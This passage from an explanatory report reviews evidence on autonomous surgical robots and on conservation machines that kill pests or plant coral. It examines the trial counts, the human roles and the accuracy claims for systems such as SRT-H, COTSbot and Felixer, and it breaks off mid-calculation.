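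The training data contain more than 18,000 demonstrations, about 20 hours in all, recorded on 34 pig gallbladders. In some of them, according to the project's page, *SRT-H* (2025), the demonstrator deliberately put the instruments in a bad position, such as a missed grasp, and then showed how to recover. Recordings of only good work would contain few examples of recovery. One of the team's videos shows the clip applier approaching both tubes at once until the high-level policy redirects it to a single tube.

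Kim and colleagues tested the system on eight gallbladders that were not in the training data. It completed all 17 tasks on each one, 136 in total, without human correction. Long sequences are difficult because each task adds another chance of failure. A robot that succeeded at each task 97% of the time, independently of the others, would complete all 17 only about 60% of the time (0.97<sup>17</sup> ≈ 0.60).

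The high-level policy chose the next step correctly 97% of the time and set the correction flag correctly 95% of the time, but it picked the right correction from 18 possibilities only 70% of the time. The robot still finished every organ, probably because a correction is a small movement and the policy runs again three seconds later. This works only while mistakes are harmless, and in a living patient a small movement in the wrong direction could tear an artery before the policy runs again.

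In a preliminary comparison, the robot was nearly 41% slower than an expert surgeon, but its movements were shorter and smoother. For this comparison, the team altered the robot's instruments to make the motions without clipping or cutting, so the surgeon could work on the same organs.

People still loaded clips and swapped tools during the tests, as a surgical nurse would. Hansen and colleagues report that people also prepared the training organs by separating the tissue around the duct and artery until both were clearly visible. A third robot arm held the gallbladder nearly upright and still, a rack supported it from below, and a clamp kept bile from leaking out. The team also excluded about 10% of the organs because of unusual anatomy, such as a duct and artery that crossed. If the team chose the eight test organs in the same way, the perfect score applies only to gallbladders with a clearly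 separate duct and artery.

The experiment left out the rest of the operation, including the dissection in which a surgeon works out which tube is which, and the removal of the gallbladder from the liver. It also left out bleeding, breathing and the other conditions of a living patient. The team added red dye to imitate blood and changed the robot's starting position, and the robot coped with both. But dye only changes the colour of the scene, and real bleeding can also hide the tube that the robot is about to clip.

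The robot operated on isolated pig organs. Hansen and colleagues report that two research assistants without clinical roles, trained by a surgical resident, recorded the demonstrations it learned from. Johns Hopkins overstated both points when it announced, according to The Robot Report, that the robot had operated on a "lifelike patient" and had learned from videos of university surgeons.

### Robots that assist while a surgeon operates

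In a more modest approach, the robot assists while the surgeon does the main work. Yonghao Long and colleagues at the Chinese University of Hong Kong tested this in a live animal in 2025. According to the university, their robot held tissue out of the way, picked up gauze and clipped a blood vessel.

The team trained the policy by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from a reward for success. All the training took place in a simulator, and the team used the policy on the real robot without retraining it. CUHK's *Embodied Intelligence Platform for Surgical Robot Automation* lists the parts that make this possible. Software first uses the endoscope image to estimate the quantities that the policy needs. The policy then chooses a movement, and a controller uses the live image to guide the instrument to its target. The policy may therefore depend less on whether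 real tissue looks like simulated tissue.

CUHK reports stable performance under different lighting and with different-looking tissue, but gives no number of attempts or success rate. The experiment is evidence that the transfer from simulator to animal can work, but it provides little evidence of how often it fails. MedTech Spectrum's *Cornerstone Robotics completes world's first clinical validation of autonomous surgery* calls the animal test a "clinical validation", a term that normally refers to patients. Separately, the company MedBot claims in Firstpost's *China’s AI robot pulls off complex surgery on pig* that a robot operated on a pig without human assistance. Firstpost adds that the technology is far from use on patients. Without a trial count and a record of what people did, such a claim cannot justify reducing supervision.

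In live-animal trials by Gao and colleagues, a robot moved only the camera, but it did so throughout the removal of a kidney from a pig. Its software recognises what the surgeon is doing, estimates which part of the scene needs attention and follows rules based on how expert assistants handle the camera. A surgeon with 27 years of experience completed the operation in 16 minutes, and the robot controlled the camera without intervention for 90.8% of that time. People stepped in only to wipe the lens.

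The second operation was harder for the robot. A surgeon with five years of experience took 35 minutes, people had to take over the camera four times, and the share without intervention fell to 76.6%. At one point a swollen loop of bowel looked like connective tissue, and the software moved the camera when it should have kept it still. Two pigs are too few to separate the effect of the surgeon's experience from differences between the animals. Still, most interventions followed unexpected events, so the robot usually needed help when the surgeon was already busy with another problem.

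Camera-based robots also have trouble judging distance. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery*, gave an inexpensive robot arm the assistant's job of catching the loose thread after each stitch and pulling it tight. They trained four policies on 160 demonstrations with a silicone pad and tested each policy 20 times while a person held the thread still. The policies succeeded in 50% to 75% of these tests. The most common failure was stopping short of the thread or going past it, and more demonstrations did not solve this. When a surgeon sewed with the robot, the best policy completed 92% of the stitches. A missed thread does little harm if the surgeon is there to pick it up, but the same depth error with a blade could injure the patient.

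### Appendectomies in live rabbits

In September 2026, Yee, Oh and colleagues reported in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* that a robot controlled by a learned policy had removed the appendix from live rabbits. The robot used electrosurgery, which cuts and seals tissue with electric current. As far as the team knows, no learned policy had done this in a living animal before.

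Their other innovation was to collect training data from hand-held instruments. Surgeons use these for most keyhole operations, but afterwards only the video remains, whereas a remotely controlled robot logs every movement the surgeon makes. Yee and colleagues attached small sensors to ordinary instruments to record their angle, depth in the body and jaw opening. A surgeon wearing no special equipment then operated on four live rabbits. The team kept 849 of 1,003 recordings, totalling 135 minutes. In most of these the surgeon rehearsed the cut without current, and only the final recording in each animal showed the surgeon dividing the appendix.

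The team then tested the policy on four other rabbits in one day, using two general-purpose robot arms. The surgeon placed the instruments, checked their position and handed over control. While the policy moved the arms, the surgeon pressed a key to set each phase of the operation: approaching the appendix, lifting it, approaching with the cutting instrument, and cutting. The surgeon could take back control at any time.

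The policy completed three of the four operations. It was in control for 34, 17 and 15 seconds, during which the surgeon did not touch the instruments. The instrument shafts never moved more than 0.84 millimetres from the entry point in the abdominal wall, within the 5-millimetre limit at which the system would have stopped the robot. All four animals survived the week of observation without visible abnormalities.

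In the fourth rabbit, the left arm's joints were in an awkward configuration at the handover. The controller stopped the arm before the policy could move it, and the team completed the operation by hand. The policy succeeded all three times it ran, but the whole system, including the handover, succeeded in three of four operations. The second figure is more relevant to a hospital because a patient depends on the whole system.

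The policy needed the surgeon's key presses because it uses only the last 0.2 seconds of images and sensor readings, which is too little to determine how far the operation has progressed. The team had built separate software to recognise the phase from the video, but in the live animals it agreed with the surgeon on only 24.6% of control steps, about the same as random guessing among four phases. The researchers attribute the failure to differences between the images from this endoscope and those in the training data. In simulated tests, replacing the correct phase with the software's estimate had reduced successful runs from 13 to four out of 16.

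The robot acted by itself and used its own view to guide each movement, but the surgeon decided when each phase began. Yee and colleagues do not claim full autonomy. Ten of the 13 authors list an affiliation with Rosota, a company in Seoul, and the manuscript was still awaiting acceptance by a robotics conference.

### Better predictions, less safe behaviour

The rabbit project also raised a concern about how developers test policies. In one common and cheap test, developers show the policy a moment from a recording it was not trained on, have it predict the next movement, and compare the prediction with what the surgeon did. The average size of the difference is the prediction error. The test doesn't require moving a robot or putting an animal at risk.

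Yee and colleagues also tested 31 designs by having each one control a simulated robot for 16 runs of 15 seconds each. A run counted as a violation if the instrument shaft strayed more than 10 millimetres from its entry point, which happened when the robot pushed hard on tissue or drove the instrument into a surface. A full approach required the robot to lift the appendix, reach the cutting site and close its jaws on the tissue without a violation.

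The next table compares five versions of one policy. All five use the same image-recognition network, which other researchers had trained on general images, but they differ in how many of its blocks the team retrained on the surgical recordings.

| Blocks retrained | Prediction error | Runs with a violation | Runs with a full approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.152 | 1 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| 1 | 0.148 | 3 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
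| 2 | 0.146 | 3 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| 3 | 0.143 | 9 of 16 | 6 of 16 |
| 4 | 0.142 | 11 of 16 | 5 of 16 |

Prediction error falls steadily from top to bottom, while violations become much more frequent, so a developer who chose the version with the lowest error would have chosen the least safe one.

A likely reason is that errors can't accumulate when a policy is tested on recordings. Each test moment begins where the surgeon's instruments actually were, regardless of the policy's previous prediction. When the policy controls the robot, its errors affect the next image, and it can drift into positions that no recording contains. A network fitted very closely to the recordings may handle those positions worse.

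An average also treats all errors as equally important. In the early recordings, the depth sensor lagged about a third of a second behind the angle sensors. When the team corrected this lag, successful lifts rose from 3 of 16 to 13 of 16, but the prediction error also rose, from 0.138 to 0.148. The uncorrected recordings were easier to predict, but a robot trained on them coordinated its movements wrongly.

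Counting only violations would also be misleading, because a robot that does nothing commits none. When controlled by a large model pre-trained for medical robots, the robot committed only two violations in 16 runs, but it never closed its jaws on tissue. The team therefore selected the version that completed the most approaches, although it had three violations in the simulator and none in later tests on a rabbit cadaver.

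These comparisons come from a simulator with assumed values for tissue stiffness, and with only 16 runs per version, chance could have strongly affected the results. The team did not test the less safe versions in live animals. But the pattern is consistent with earlier robotics research, which found that prediction error does not reliably forecast success. A manufacturer that reports only how closely its policy matches recorded operations has not shown that the robot is safe to run.

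The finding also weakens Yee and colleagues' conclusion that a policy for living tissue must be trained on living tissue. Their evidence is that prior training on cadaver recordings reduced prediction error only when live recordings were scarce. But this comparison relies on prediction error, the measure that had failed in the simulator. Policies with and without the prior training also passed the same acceptance tests, and the team did not compare them in animals.

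### Steering a catheter to the neck

Robots can also reach soft tissue from the inside, through blood vessels. In a thrombectomy for stroke, a doctor removes a clot blocking an artery in the brain. The doctor pushes a thin wire and a catheter, a flexible tube, from the groin or wrist up through the neck into the brain. The treatment helps less the later it is given, and few hospitals have specialists who can perform it. In the UK, 4.4% of patients admitted with a stroke receive it, while an estimated 15% could benefit.

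Robertshaw, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe Autonomous Robotic Endovascular Interventions using World Models*, automated navigation from the groin to the internal carotid artery in the neck, which they divided into five tasks. The robot did not enter the brain or remove a clot. Its software included a world model, which was trained to predict the result of each possible movement. Before the robot moved, the software tested short sequences of movements in the world model and selected the most promising. The team compared this with an established method that chooses movements without predicting their results.

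Both methods learned by trial and error in simulated vessels built from the scans of ten patients. They received the positions of the wire, the catheter and the target, but no picture of the vessel walls. In simulated vessels from five other patients, the world model reached the target in 58% of runs and the established method in 36%. The average force at the tip of the wire was 0.15 newtons, a tenth of the force the researchers take as the threshold for rupturing a vessel. However, the simulated walls were rigid, and the team did not measure forces in its physical tests.

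The physical tests took place in a mock operating room, using X-ray images and a transparent 3D-printed model of the vessels. The world model succeeded in 17 of 25 runs (68%) and the established method in 15 of 25 (60%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The printed model also copied the anatomy of one of the ten patients in the training data, so the physical tests do not show how either method would handle a new patient's vessels.

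Both methods failed every time at one task, which required the robot to steer a straight catheter into the left common carotid artery, where it leaves the aorta at a sharp angle. A human expert could not do this either and would use a catheter with a bent tip. Without this task, the success rates rise to 17 of 20 and 15 of 20. The world model had succeeded at the same task in 38% of simulated runs, so at least this manoeuvre was easier in simulation than with the physical robot. Robertshaw and colleagues suggest that differences in friction and catheter properties may explain the gap.

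The world model's eight failures in the physical tests would not all be equally dangerous in a patient:

- **Running out of time.** Four runs exceeded the limit of five minutes. In a stroke this costs valuable time, but a doctor can notice it easily and take over.
- **Getting stuck.** In two runs the wire entered the left carotid artery but could not reach the target farther up.
- **Taking the wrong branch.** One run steered into an artery that did not lead to the target.
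- **Leaving the model.** In one run the device came out where the aorta begins. In a patient, that opening leads to the heart.

The established method took the wrong branch four times, left the model twice and once could not recover after the device coiled up. Its other three failures were timeouts. The world model may therefore fail in less harmful ways, which a success rate alone would not show, but the numbers are too small to confirm this.

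### Settings, trials and human roles compared

The experiments differ too much in task and setting to rank the robots by success rate, and most include too few trials to reliably estimate how often the robot would fail.

| Experiment | Setting | Trials | What people did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAR, bowel stitching | In vivo, pigs | 4 animals | Marked the tissue, approved the plan | More consistent stitches than experts; 66% correct at first attempt |
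| SRT-H, Kim and colleagues | Ex vivo, pig gallbladders | 8 organs, 17 tasks each | Loaded clips, changed tools | All tasks completed without intervention |
| Assistive tasks, CUHK | In vivo, live animal | Number not given | Surgeon led the animal testing | Three kinds of task completed; no success rate given |
| Camera control, Gao and colleagues | In vivo, pigs | 2 operations | Surgeon performed the operation; people wiped the lens and took over the camera when needed | No intervention for 90.8% and 76.6% of the time |
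| Thread handling, Wang and colleagues | In vitro, silicone | 20 per policy | Held the thread still | 50% to 75% success |
| Appendectomy, Yee and colleagues | In vivo, rabbits | 4 animals | Placed the instruments, selected each phase, could take over | 3 of 4 completed |
| Catheter with world model, Robertshaw and colleagues | Simulation | 250 runs | Set the tasks and targets | 58% success |
| Catheter with world model, Robertshaw and colleagues | In vitro, printed vessels | 25 runs | Set the tasks and targets | 68% success; one of five tasks always failed |

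## Robots that find and kill pest animals and weeds

Some conservation machines are built to kill, so a wrong identification can kill a native animal. They must detect something, identify it, decide whether to act, deliver the dose and confirm the result. Researchers in Australia have tested three such machines in the field. COTSbot is a reef robot that injects crown-of-thorns starfish, and it now has a smaller successor, RangerBot. Felixer is a stationary device that squirts poison gel onto passing feral cats and foxes. AutoWeed is a camera-guided sprayer that fits onto ordinary farm machinery and treats weeds in sugarcane.

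| Step | COTSbot | Felixer | AutoWeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Cameras facing the seabed | Laser beams across an animal's path | Cameras |
| Identify | Trained image software | Fixed rule on size, shape and speed; newer units add trained image software | Trained image software |
| Decide | A person in early trials, later the robot while people watched | The device | The device |
| Deliver | Injection of bile salts | Poison gel on the fur | Herbicide |
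| Confirm | No check described | Photograph of the animal; in trials, staff also looked for carcasses | In trials, researchers measured how many weeds died |

A person approved each kill only in COTSbot's early trials. People control Felixer and AutoWeed indirectly, by choosing where and how to use them and by checking the results afterwards.

### How COTSbot injects a starfish

COTSbot has two cameras that look down for starfish and one that looks ahead for navigation. Its on-board computer processes more than seven images a second, which is fast enough to guide both the robot and its injection arm, according to Vision Systems Design's *Autonomous underwater vehicle designed to destroy harmful starfish successfully deployed* (2017).

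ASME explains that the robot's camera works best 1.1 metres above the reef. The image loses focus at closer range, and the software can't tell starfish from coral from higher up. The arm reaches only 0.9 metres, so when the software finds a starfish, the robot drops, fires the needle, retracts it and climbs back in about five seconds. Its developers didn't keep it lower the whole time because it would have been more likely to hit coral and get stuck.

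Anyone supervising an autonomous run has less than five seconds to notice a mistake and stop the injection. The robot also carries enough bile salts for 200 injections, so if its software consistently mistakes another animal for a starfish, it could repeat the error many times before returning to the boat.

Confirming the result is harder because the starfish dies slowly. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, says almost nothing is left of an injected starfish within 24 hours. By then the robot is elsewhere, so it can count only injections unless it returns to check for deaths. QUT said in 2018 that the injection "doesn't affect anything else on the reef". This is reassuring about leftover poison but does not cover an animal the robot injects by mistake.

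### What the accuracy figures measured

The developers built their first detector to count crown-of-thorns starfish. These starfish vary in colour, curl up and hide under coral, so the detector, described in *Toward Robust Image Detection of Crown-of-Thorns Starfish for Autonomous Population Monitoring* (Clement, Dunbabin and Wyeth, 2005), used the texture of their thorns. It compared the pattern of light and dark pixels in each part of an image with 27 sample textures, 12 from starfish and 15 from coral and other surfaces.

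The team tested it on 80 still photographs. It was right about whether a starfish was present in 65% of them and counted the starfish correctly in 48%. It found none in 17% of the images although one was present, and it mistook something else for a starfish at a rate of 31%. Many of the errors occurred because images were out of focus or taken from high above the reef. The paper is inconsistent about its main result, because its conclusion describes the 65% as the share of starfish images in which the software found a starfish. A false positive produces a wrong count in a survey that people check afterwards, but the same error rate would be unacceptable on a robot with a needle.

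COTSbot needed a better detector, so Dayoub, Dunbabin and Corke (2015) trained new software on underwater footage and added a tracker that follows a suspected starfish from one image to the next (*Robotic detection and tracking of Crown-of-Thorns starfish*). They tested the system in a laboratory, where a robot arm moved a camera over life-size pictures of starfish on a reef. According to ASME, the team had also tried 3D-printed starfish, but the software did not recognize them because they looked too unlike real ones. Printed photographs solved that problem, but they are flat and do not reproduce moving water or changing light.

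IEEE Spectrum's *Poison-Injecting Robot Submarine Assassinates Sea Stars to Save Coral Reefs* reported a claim of detection performance "well over 99%" a month before the team presented this work. The robot had not yet worked on the Great Barrier Reef. *New robot has invasive reef starfish in its sights* (2015) dates the Moreton Bay trials to around the start of September that year, but those trials did not test whether the robot could recognise starfish. The first 99% figure therefore cannot describe how the robot performed when hunting live starfish.

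For the reef trials that followed, ASME reports several hundred runs, usually about 20 a day, with "many" starfish injected and 99% accuracy. During the approval stage, a researcher judged every injection the robot proposed, which should have produced excellent evidence. The share of proposals accepted would be the robot's precision, the proportion of its positive identifications that are correct. But the developers' public accounts don't give the number of proposals or refusals.

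The best-known figure comes from QUT's *Robot reef protector sees a new way to check Great Barrier Reef* (2018), which announced that RangerBot could identify the starfish "with 99.4% accuracy". QUT did not say how many images or animals it used, where they came from, or who checked the answers. Smithsonian Magazine's *Sea-Star Murdering Robots Are Deployed in the Great Barrier Reef* gives the same figure for the older COTSbot, as the rate at which it recognised starfish. QUT's project page still lists the figure as accuracy in detecting starfish.

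These descriptions could refer to three different measurements:

- **Share of starfish found.** The robot would miss six starfish in every 1,000, which divers could deal with later.
- **Precision.** Six of every 1,000 injections would go into something else.
- **Share of all images classified correctly.** This would reveal little about wrong injections without the number of images that contained a starfish, since false positives can outnumber correct identifications when starfish are rare.

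The difference between misses and false positives also matters when developers borrow a detector from another project. Reef surveys aim to find every visible starfish, so *The CSIRO Crown-of-Thorn Starfish Detection Dataset* prioritizes avoiding misses, whereas COTSbot's developers cared more about avoiding false positives. A detector tuned for surveys could therefore be a poor choice for a robot that injects starfish.

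### Divers still do the killing

Starfish control in 2025 and 2026 relied on human divers. The control program killed 64,879 starfish in 17,528 hours of underwater work in 2025–26, according to the Great Barrier Reef Marine Park Authority's *Crown of thorns starfish control program*. Snorkellers towed behind small boats look for outbreaks, and divers then search the reef and inject each starfish with vinegar or ox bile. In August 2025 the authority described a fleet of six vessels with trained dive teams that cull by hand on about 200 reefs a year. Neither account mentions robots, though the authority says it will look to adopt new technologies as they become available.

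The totals work out to one starfish for every 16 minutes underwater, so the divers must spend most of their time searching. A robot that injects in five seconds would save little time unless it also searched well. According to QUT, RangerBot can stay underwater almost three times as long as a diver and can work at night, which would help with searching. However, divers keep returning to a site until they find fewer than three starfish in 40 minutes, or fewer than one where coral is sparse. The last starfish are likely to be well hidden, and COTSbot's developers intended to leave those to divers.

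No independent field trial of either robot's injections appears to have been published. For *Crown of Thorns Starfish On the Great Barrier Reef*, Dunn (2024) searched online and found no video of COTSbot or RangerBot injecting a starfish, and no mention of RangerBot doing so after 2018. Dunn works for a company that makes competing remotely controlled drones, and the article was a draft under review. The search does not rule out injections, but its result is consistent with the official accounts, in which divers do all the culling. The Australian Institute of Marine Science took part in RangerBot trials before the 2018 launch, but QUT's announcement gives no results from them.

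Other work has not filled the gap. In 2016 Oakford Offshore tested a remotely controlled vehicle with an injection arm, but its operators told Dunn that they saw only two starfish, far too few to measure anything. *Design of the COTS Control Innovation Program* (Fletcher, Bonin and colleagues, 2021) listed the use of remotely controlled vehicles in water too deep for divers as an open question and marked it "Not pursued". *A Cooperative Dynamic Task Assignment Framework for COTSBot AUVs* (Abbasi, MahmoudZadeh and Yazdani, 2021) describes a simulation of a fleet of COTSbots that share out clusters of starfish. The simulation does not test whether a real robot would inject the right animals.

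### How Felixer recognises a cat

The evidence on Felixer is much better, because researchers have published counts of what passed the device and what it fired at. Cats prefer live prey, so poisoned baits work well only when prey is scarce. Felixer does not depend on hunger, because it stands beside a track, fence or watercourse and squirts poisonous gel onto the flank of a passing cat, which swallows the gel when it grooms itself.

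Rickards, Read and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Felixer cat control device safe for marsupial carnivores?*, describe the decision rule of the standard sensor version. Four laser range-finders form a diamond, and a camera takes a photograph whenever something breaks a beam. The device classifies an animal as a target only if it meets all of these conditions:

1. It breaks the two activation beams at the same time and at about the same distance.
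2. It does not break the top beam, which rules out taller animals.
3. It does not block the bottom beam for longer than a walking cat's legs would, which rules out animals with low-slung bodies.
4. It moves between the sensors at about the average speed of a cat or fox.

If an animal passes the test, the device fires a cartridge at it without human approval. The cartridge contains 8 milligrams of 1080, a poison Australian pest controllers commonly use. The device runs on solar power, holds 20 cartridges and resets itself after each shot, according to *Feral cat management tool*. Users can choose stricter or looser settings, and newer models combine the lasers with a camera and image-recognition software.

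Chambers, Wayne and colleagues (2023), in *Felixer™ Grooming Traps For Mesoscale Feral Cat Control*, note that the algorithm is proprietary, so outsiders cannot inspect its exact thresholds. The published outline still helps explain many errors. If the device fires at the wrong animal, researchers can compare the animal's height, legs and gait with the four conditions. An error by a trained image classifier would be much harder to explain.

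Felixer also has protections besides identification. An animal that doesn't groom itself thoroughly may swallow little of the gel. The poison comes from native plants, and *Target specificity of the felixer grooming 'trap'* notes that Australian wildlife that evolved with these plants is less sensitive to it than introduced cats and foxes are.

### What Felixer fired at

Three trials used live poison. Natural Resources Kangaroo Island's *Successful toxic trial of grooming traps complete* describes six devices on a single farm. *Effectiveness of the Felixer grooming trap for the control of feral cats* reports on 20 devices that ran for six weeks in arid South Australia. In the longest trial, Pedler, Read and colleagues (2024) ran up to nine devices over 30 months in a desert national park in New South Wales (*Operational field trialling of Felixer™ grooming traps*). Rickards and colleagues,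 working mostly in Tasmania, set their devices to take photographs without firing and recorded which animals the devices would have shot.

| Trial | Cats classified as targets | Other animals and objects classified as targets |
|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo Island, live poison | 13 of 20 | None in more than 1,300 encounters |
| Arid South Australia, live poison | 33 firings, all at cats | None of 1,024 |
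| New South Wales desert, live poison | 292 of 1,144 passes | 11 of about 16,300 |
| Mostly Tasmania, photographs only | 48% of passes | 23% of Tasmanian devil passes, 12% of wombat passes, under 1% of quoll passes |

Pedler and colleagues report that the devices were 99.93% accurate at leaving non-targets alone. About 70% of these non-targets were vehicles, small rodents and wind-blown debris or moving plants, which are easy to tell from a cat. Precision, the share of shots fired at intended targets, is more informative. It was 96%, as the devices fired 304 times, at 292 cats, one fox and 11 non-targets. Nine of the 11 were kangaroos moving slowly on all fours, one was a tumbleweed in a dust storm, and one was a greater bilby, a threatened native mammal the project was trying to protect. The devices never fired at people, who passed them 273 times.

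The devices fired at 0.4% of passing kangaroos in the strict mode, which the park service required for the first two years, and at 2.3% in the looser mode. The newer model with image recognition fired at no non-target animals in 601 device-nights. At the older models' rate it would have made only one or two errors in that time, so the absence of errors may be due to chance.

Because of this caution, the devices let about three-quarters of passing cats go. For conservation, missing a cat is usually a better mistake than targeting the wrong animal, because the cat may come back. But missing cats slows the work. The devices caught more cats in earlier field tests, and *Target specificity of the felixer grooming 'trap'* reported that they recognised 82%.

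The Tasmanian results show that the error rate depends strongly on which species are present. The devices classified only one of 507 spotted-tailed quoll passes and none of 154 eastern quoll passes as a target, although Rickards and colleagues had expected trouble with quolls, which are native carnivores about the size of a cat. The spotted-tailed quoll's shorter legs probably leave its body low enough to block the bottom beam, and most quolls ran past with a different gait. Tasmanian devils, which are endangered, are closer to cats in size, shape and movement, and the devices would have fired in 122 of 528 devil passes. Results from the desert could not have revealed this risk because there are no devils there.

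A shot from the device does not always kill the animal. Rickards and colleagues compared the dose in one cartridge with each species' LD50, the dose per kilogram of body weight that kills half the animals that receive it. The LD50 for a devil is 4.2 milligrams per kilogram, so an 8-milligram cartridge contains that dose only for an animal of up to 1.9 kilograms. An adult devil weighs several times as much. The LD50 for an eastern grey kangaroo is 0.29 milligrams per kilogram, so one cartridge is enough for an animal of about 28 kilograms, provided that it swallows all the gel. The devices target eastern grey kangaroos (three of 45 passes) less often than devils, but each shot is potentially much more dangerous. Young devils are also at risk, and since the device resets itself, an animal that returns could receive a second dose.

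Rickards and colleagues therefore advise land managers to survey the species at a site before loading the poison, and to avoid seasons when vulnerable young are present. *Felixer trials in the southern jarrah forest* (2023), from Western Australia's Department of Biodiversity, Conservation and Attractions, describes a similar precaution. Before using poison, researchers tested the device on numbats, a small native marsupial, in pens and then in the field with photographs only.

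### Whether the cats died and their numbers fell

A photograph can show that a Felixer shot a cat, but it can't confirm the death because the cat dies out of sight. Pedler and colleagues fitted nine cats with satellite collars that sent an alert if the animal had not moved for 12 hours. Staff then went to the carcass, looked for gel and its pink dye, and had tissue tested for 1080 if they found neither. In the South Australian trial, the only two radio-collared cats that set off a Felixer both died, but two animals are too few to estimate how often a shot kills.

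There is encouraging but limited evidence that Felixers reduce cat populations. Over 12 months, Pedler and colleagues recorded less cat activity in a partly fenced 10,400-hectare area with Felixers than in a neighbouring area with no cat control. The two areas also differed in fencing, so the Felixers may not explain the whole difference. Single cats broke into a fenced refuge on two occasions, and the Felixers removed one of them. Frequent technical faults put devices out of action and took up staff time, so Felixers can still need a lot of human work even though nobody has to approve their shots.

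The Department of Biodiversity, Conservation and Attractions concluded that sustained reductions in cat numbers over about 14,000 hectares would require long-term use of the devices, because new cats may quickly move into cleared areas. It also warned that people interfering with the devices could create security and safety risks.

### Weed sprayers and camera-equipped traps

When AutoWeed's software detects a weed among the sugarcane, it opens the sprayer. *Precision Robotic Spot-Spraying* (2024) describes field trials in Queensland's Burdekin region that measured the reduction in herbicide use, the share of weeds killed and the amount of herbicide in water afterwards. Nobody approves individual sprays, and a person could hardly do so from a moving machine.

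These measurements cover a whole field rather than individual plants. That is reasonable on a farm, where one mistakenly sprayed cane plant matters little and the alternative is to spray everything. On land with rare native plants, a manager would also need to know how often the sprayer mistakes each of them for a weed. The manager can't learn this from the sugarcane results, because the software has only had to tell weeds from one crop.

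Traps that use a camera to decide when to close or fire have the same difficulty with unfamiliar places. In a 2018 study described by R&D World, researchers at the California Institute of Technology tested animal-detection software on photographs from 20 wildlife-camera locations. The software did extremely well at the locations where they had trained it and poorly at new ones. The cameras in the study only took pictures, but a trap that kills using similar software would need a test at each new site before anyone armed it.

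### Whether a machine should kill without approval

The ethical objection starts from the view that killing an animal is serious enough that a person should decide on each death. A person can notice something the designers did not foresee, such as a pet or an animal with young, and hold back. Felixer's lasers measure size, shape and speed, none of which distinguishes a feral cat from a pet. A person can also be asked to explain a bad decision, but when a machine kills the wrong animal, the designer, the owner and whoever chose the site can each blame the others. Because a machine reduces the cost and effort of killing, people may also use it more widely and with less thought than they would a rifle.

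Supporters can reply that people already kill animals without approving each death. A poisoned bait kills whatever eats it, and a leg-hold trap closes on whatever steps on it. *Measuring the Welfare Impact of Soft-Catch Leg-Hold Trapping for Feral Cats* (Surtees, Calver and Mawson, 2019) examined 431 non-target animals caught in cat traps at six Western Australian sites over 18 years and found that birds were at the greatest risk of serious injury. A device that checks the animal before it acts is an improvement on such methods, even if it sometimes makes mistakes.

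The reply is plausible for Felixer, but the evidence does not show how much better the device is. The 431 animals cannot be compared with Felixer's 11 stray shots because there is no matching number of cats for that total. Designers can also make baits more selective. *Assessing Risks to Non-Target Species during Poison Baiting Programs for Feral Cats* describes baits with the poison inside a hard capsule, which native animals are more likely to spit out.

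Baits can also cover large areas. *Evaluating the efficacy of a landscape scale feral cat control program* estimates that baiting killed 85%, 36% and 82% of the cats in an area of Western Australia in three successive years, based on seven to 11 collared cats each year. If managers replaced baits with Felixers and removed fewer cats, they might poison fewer native animals, but cats might kill more of them. Felixers use the same poison as many baits, so selecting targets better does not change how the cats die.

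COTSbot is designed to kill crown-of-thorns starfish by injection, a job already done by trained divers who look at each starfish before injecting it. CSIRO reports no negative effects on the marine environment from the divers' injections, and a robot would have to match that record on reefs that divers can reach. In deeper water, the alternative may be no control at all, and some mistaken injections might be acceptable if the robot saved enough coral. To judge whether they are, reef managers would need to know how many other animals COTSbot injects for each starfish it kills. Its developers have not published that figure.

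## Robots that plant, restore and survey

A robot boat that releases young coral over sand wastes the coral. A drone that flies too close disturbs the animals it is meant to count, and an underwater vehicle that breaks down in the open ocean may never be recovered. These mistakes are usually less serious than injecting the wrong animal, so people can tolerate more of them, and some survey vehicles already work for months without supervision. In coral restoration, however, it can take a year or more to find out whether the robot made a mistake.

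### How a robot boat decides where to release larvae

Corals on the Great Barrier Reef release eggs and sperm on a few nights each year. Restoration teams collect the floating spawn, or breed corals in tanks, and raise the larvae for several days until they are ready to settle. The teams then release the larvae over a damaged reef, or let them settle on small ceramic devices and drop those onto the reef. Larvae tend to settle on solid rock and near hard corals, and rarely on sand, loose rubble or algae, so a robot has to identify the type of seabed before it releases larvae or devices.

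*Reconfigurable Robots for Scaling Reef Restoration* describes FloatyBoat, an inflatable robot boat that carries a 100-litre bag of larvae. It works in four steps:

1. A person plans the route in an app, and the boat follows it to within half a metre.
2. A camera under the boat photographs the seabed.
3. Image software on board classifies each picture as suitable or unsuitable. Its developers trained it on photographs that they had labelled with the help of marine scientists.
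4. The pumps release larvae over suitable seabed and stop over unsuitable seabed.

The best version of the software classified more than 99% of test photographs correctly. In 2021 two boats covered about 1,090 square metres of reef at Lizard Island, while people working by hand covered about 50. At one reef, only 47% of the seabed on the route was suitable for larvae, so a boat that pumped constantly would have released 53% of its larvae in the wrong places. The software reduced this to about 0.1%. At the other reef, 90% was suitable, so there was much less waste to prevent.

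The researchers obtained these figures by labelling the boats' own pictures afterwards, so the figures measure how well the software agreed with people about what was under the boat. Larvae drift before they settle, and the paper does not report how many settled or survived.

The operator's app showed roughly how many larvae were left and marked suitable seabed along the route. The connection was too slow to send live pictures, so the operator could not check the software's classifications during the run.

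### Dropping corals on ceramic devices

QUT and the Australian Institute of Marine Science (AIMS) have developed a Deployment Guidance System for the ceramic devices. According to AIMS's *Humans are working with robotics and AI to restore coral reefs* (2025), a computer model built on ecologists' knowledge first selects promising sites. On the water, the system can steer the boat like an autopilot, examine the seabed through cameras and release devices in suitable places. The *Final Summary Report* (2026) of the Reef Restoration and Adaptation Program (RRAP) describes the same intended sequence, with the seabed check immediately before the automated release.

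*AI-driven Dispensing of Coral Reseeding Devices for Broad-scale Restoration* (Raine, Olivastri and colleagues, 2025) describes software that decides when to release a coral reseeding device from a boat. It divides each image into patches and classifies each patch as suitable for a device, unsuitable, or already covered by coral. A second, smaller program uses the number and arrangement of suitable patches to calculate a probability, and the system releases a device if that probability is above a set threshold. Operators can raise the threshold when devices are scarce, which wastes fewer of them but misses more good places. The calculation takes about a fifth of a second, during which a boat moving at one metre per second travels about 20 centimetres.

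The system made the same decision as an expert ecologist for 77.8% of images. Its precision was about 60%, and it found about 67% of the places the ecologist considered suitable. From these three figures one can work out what would happen in 1,000 typical images:

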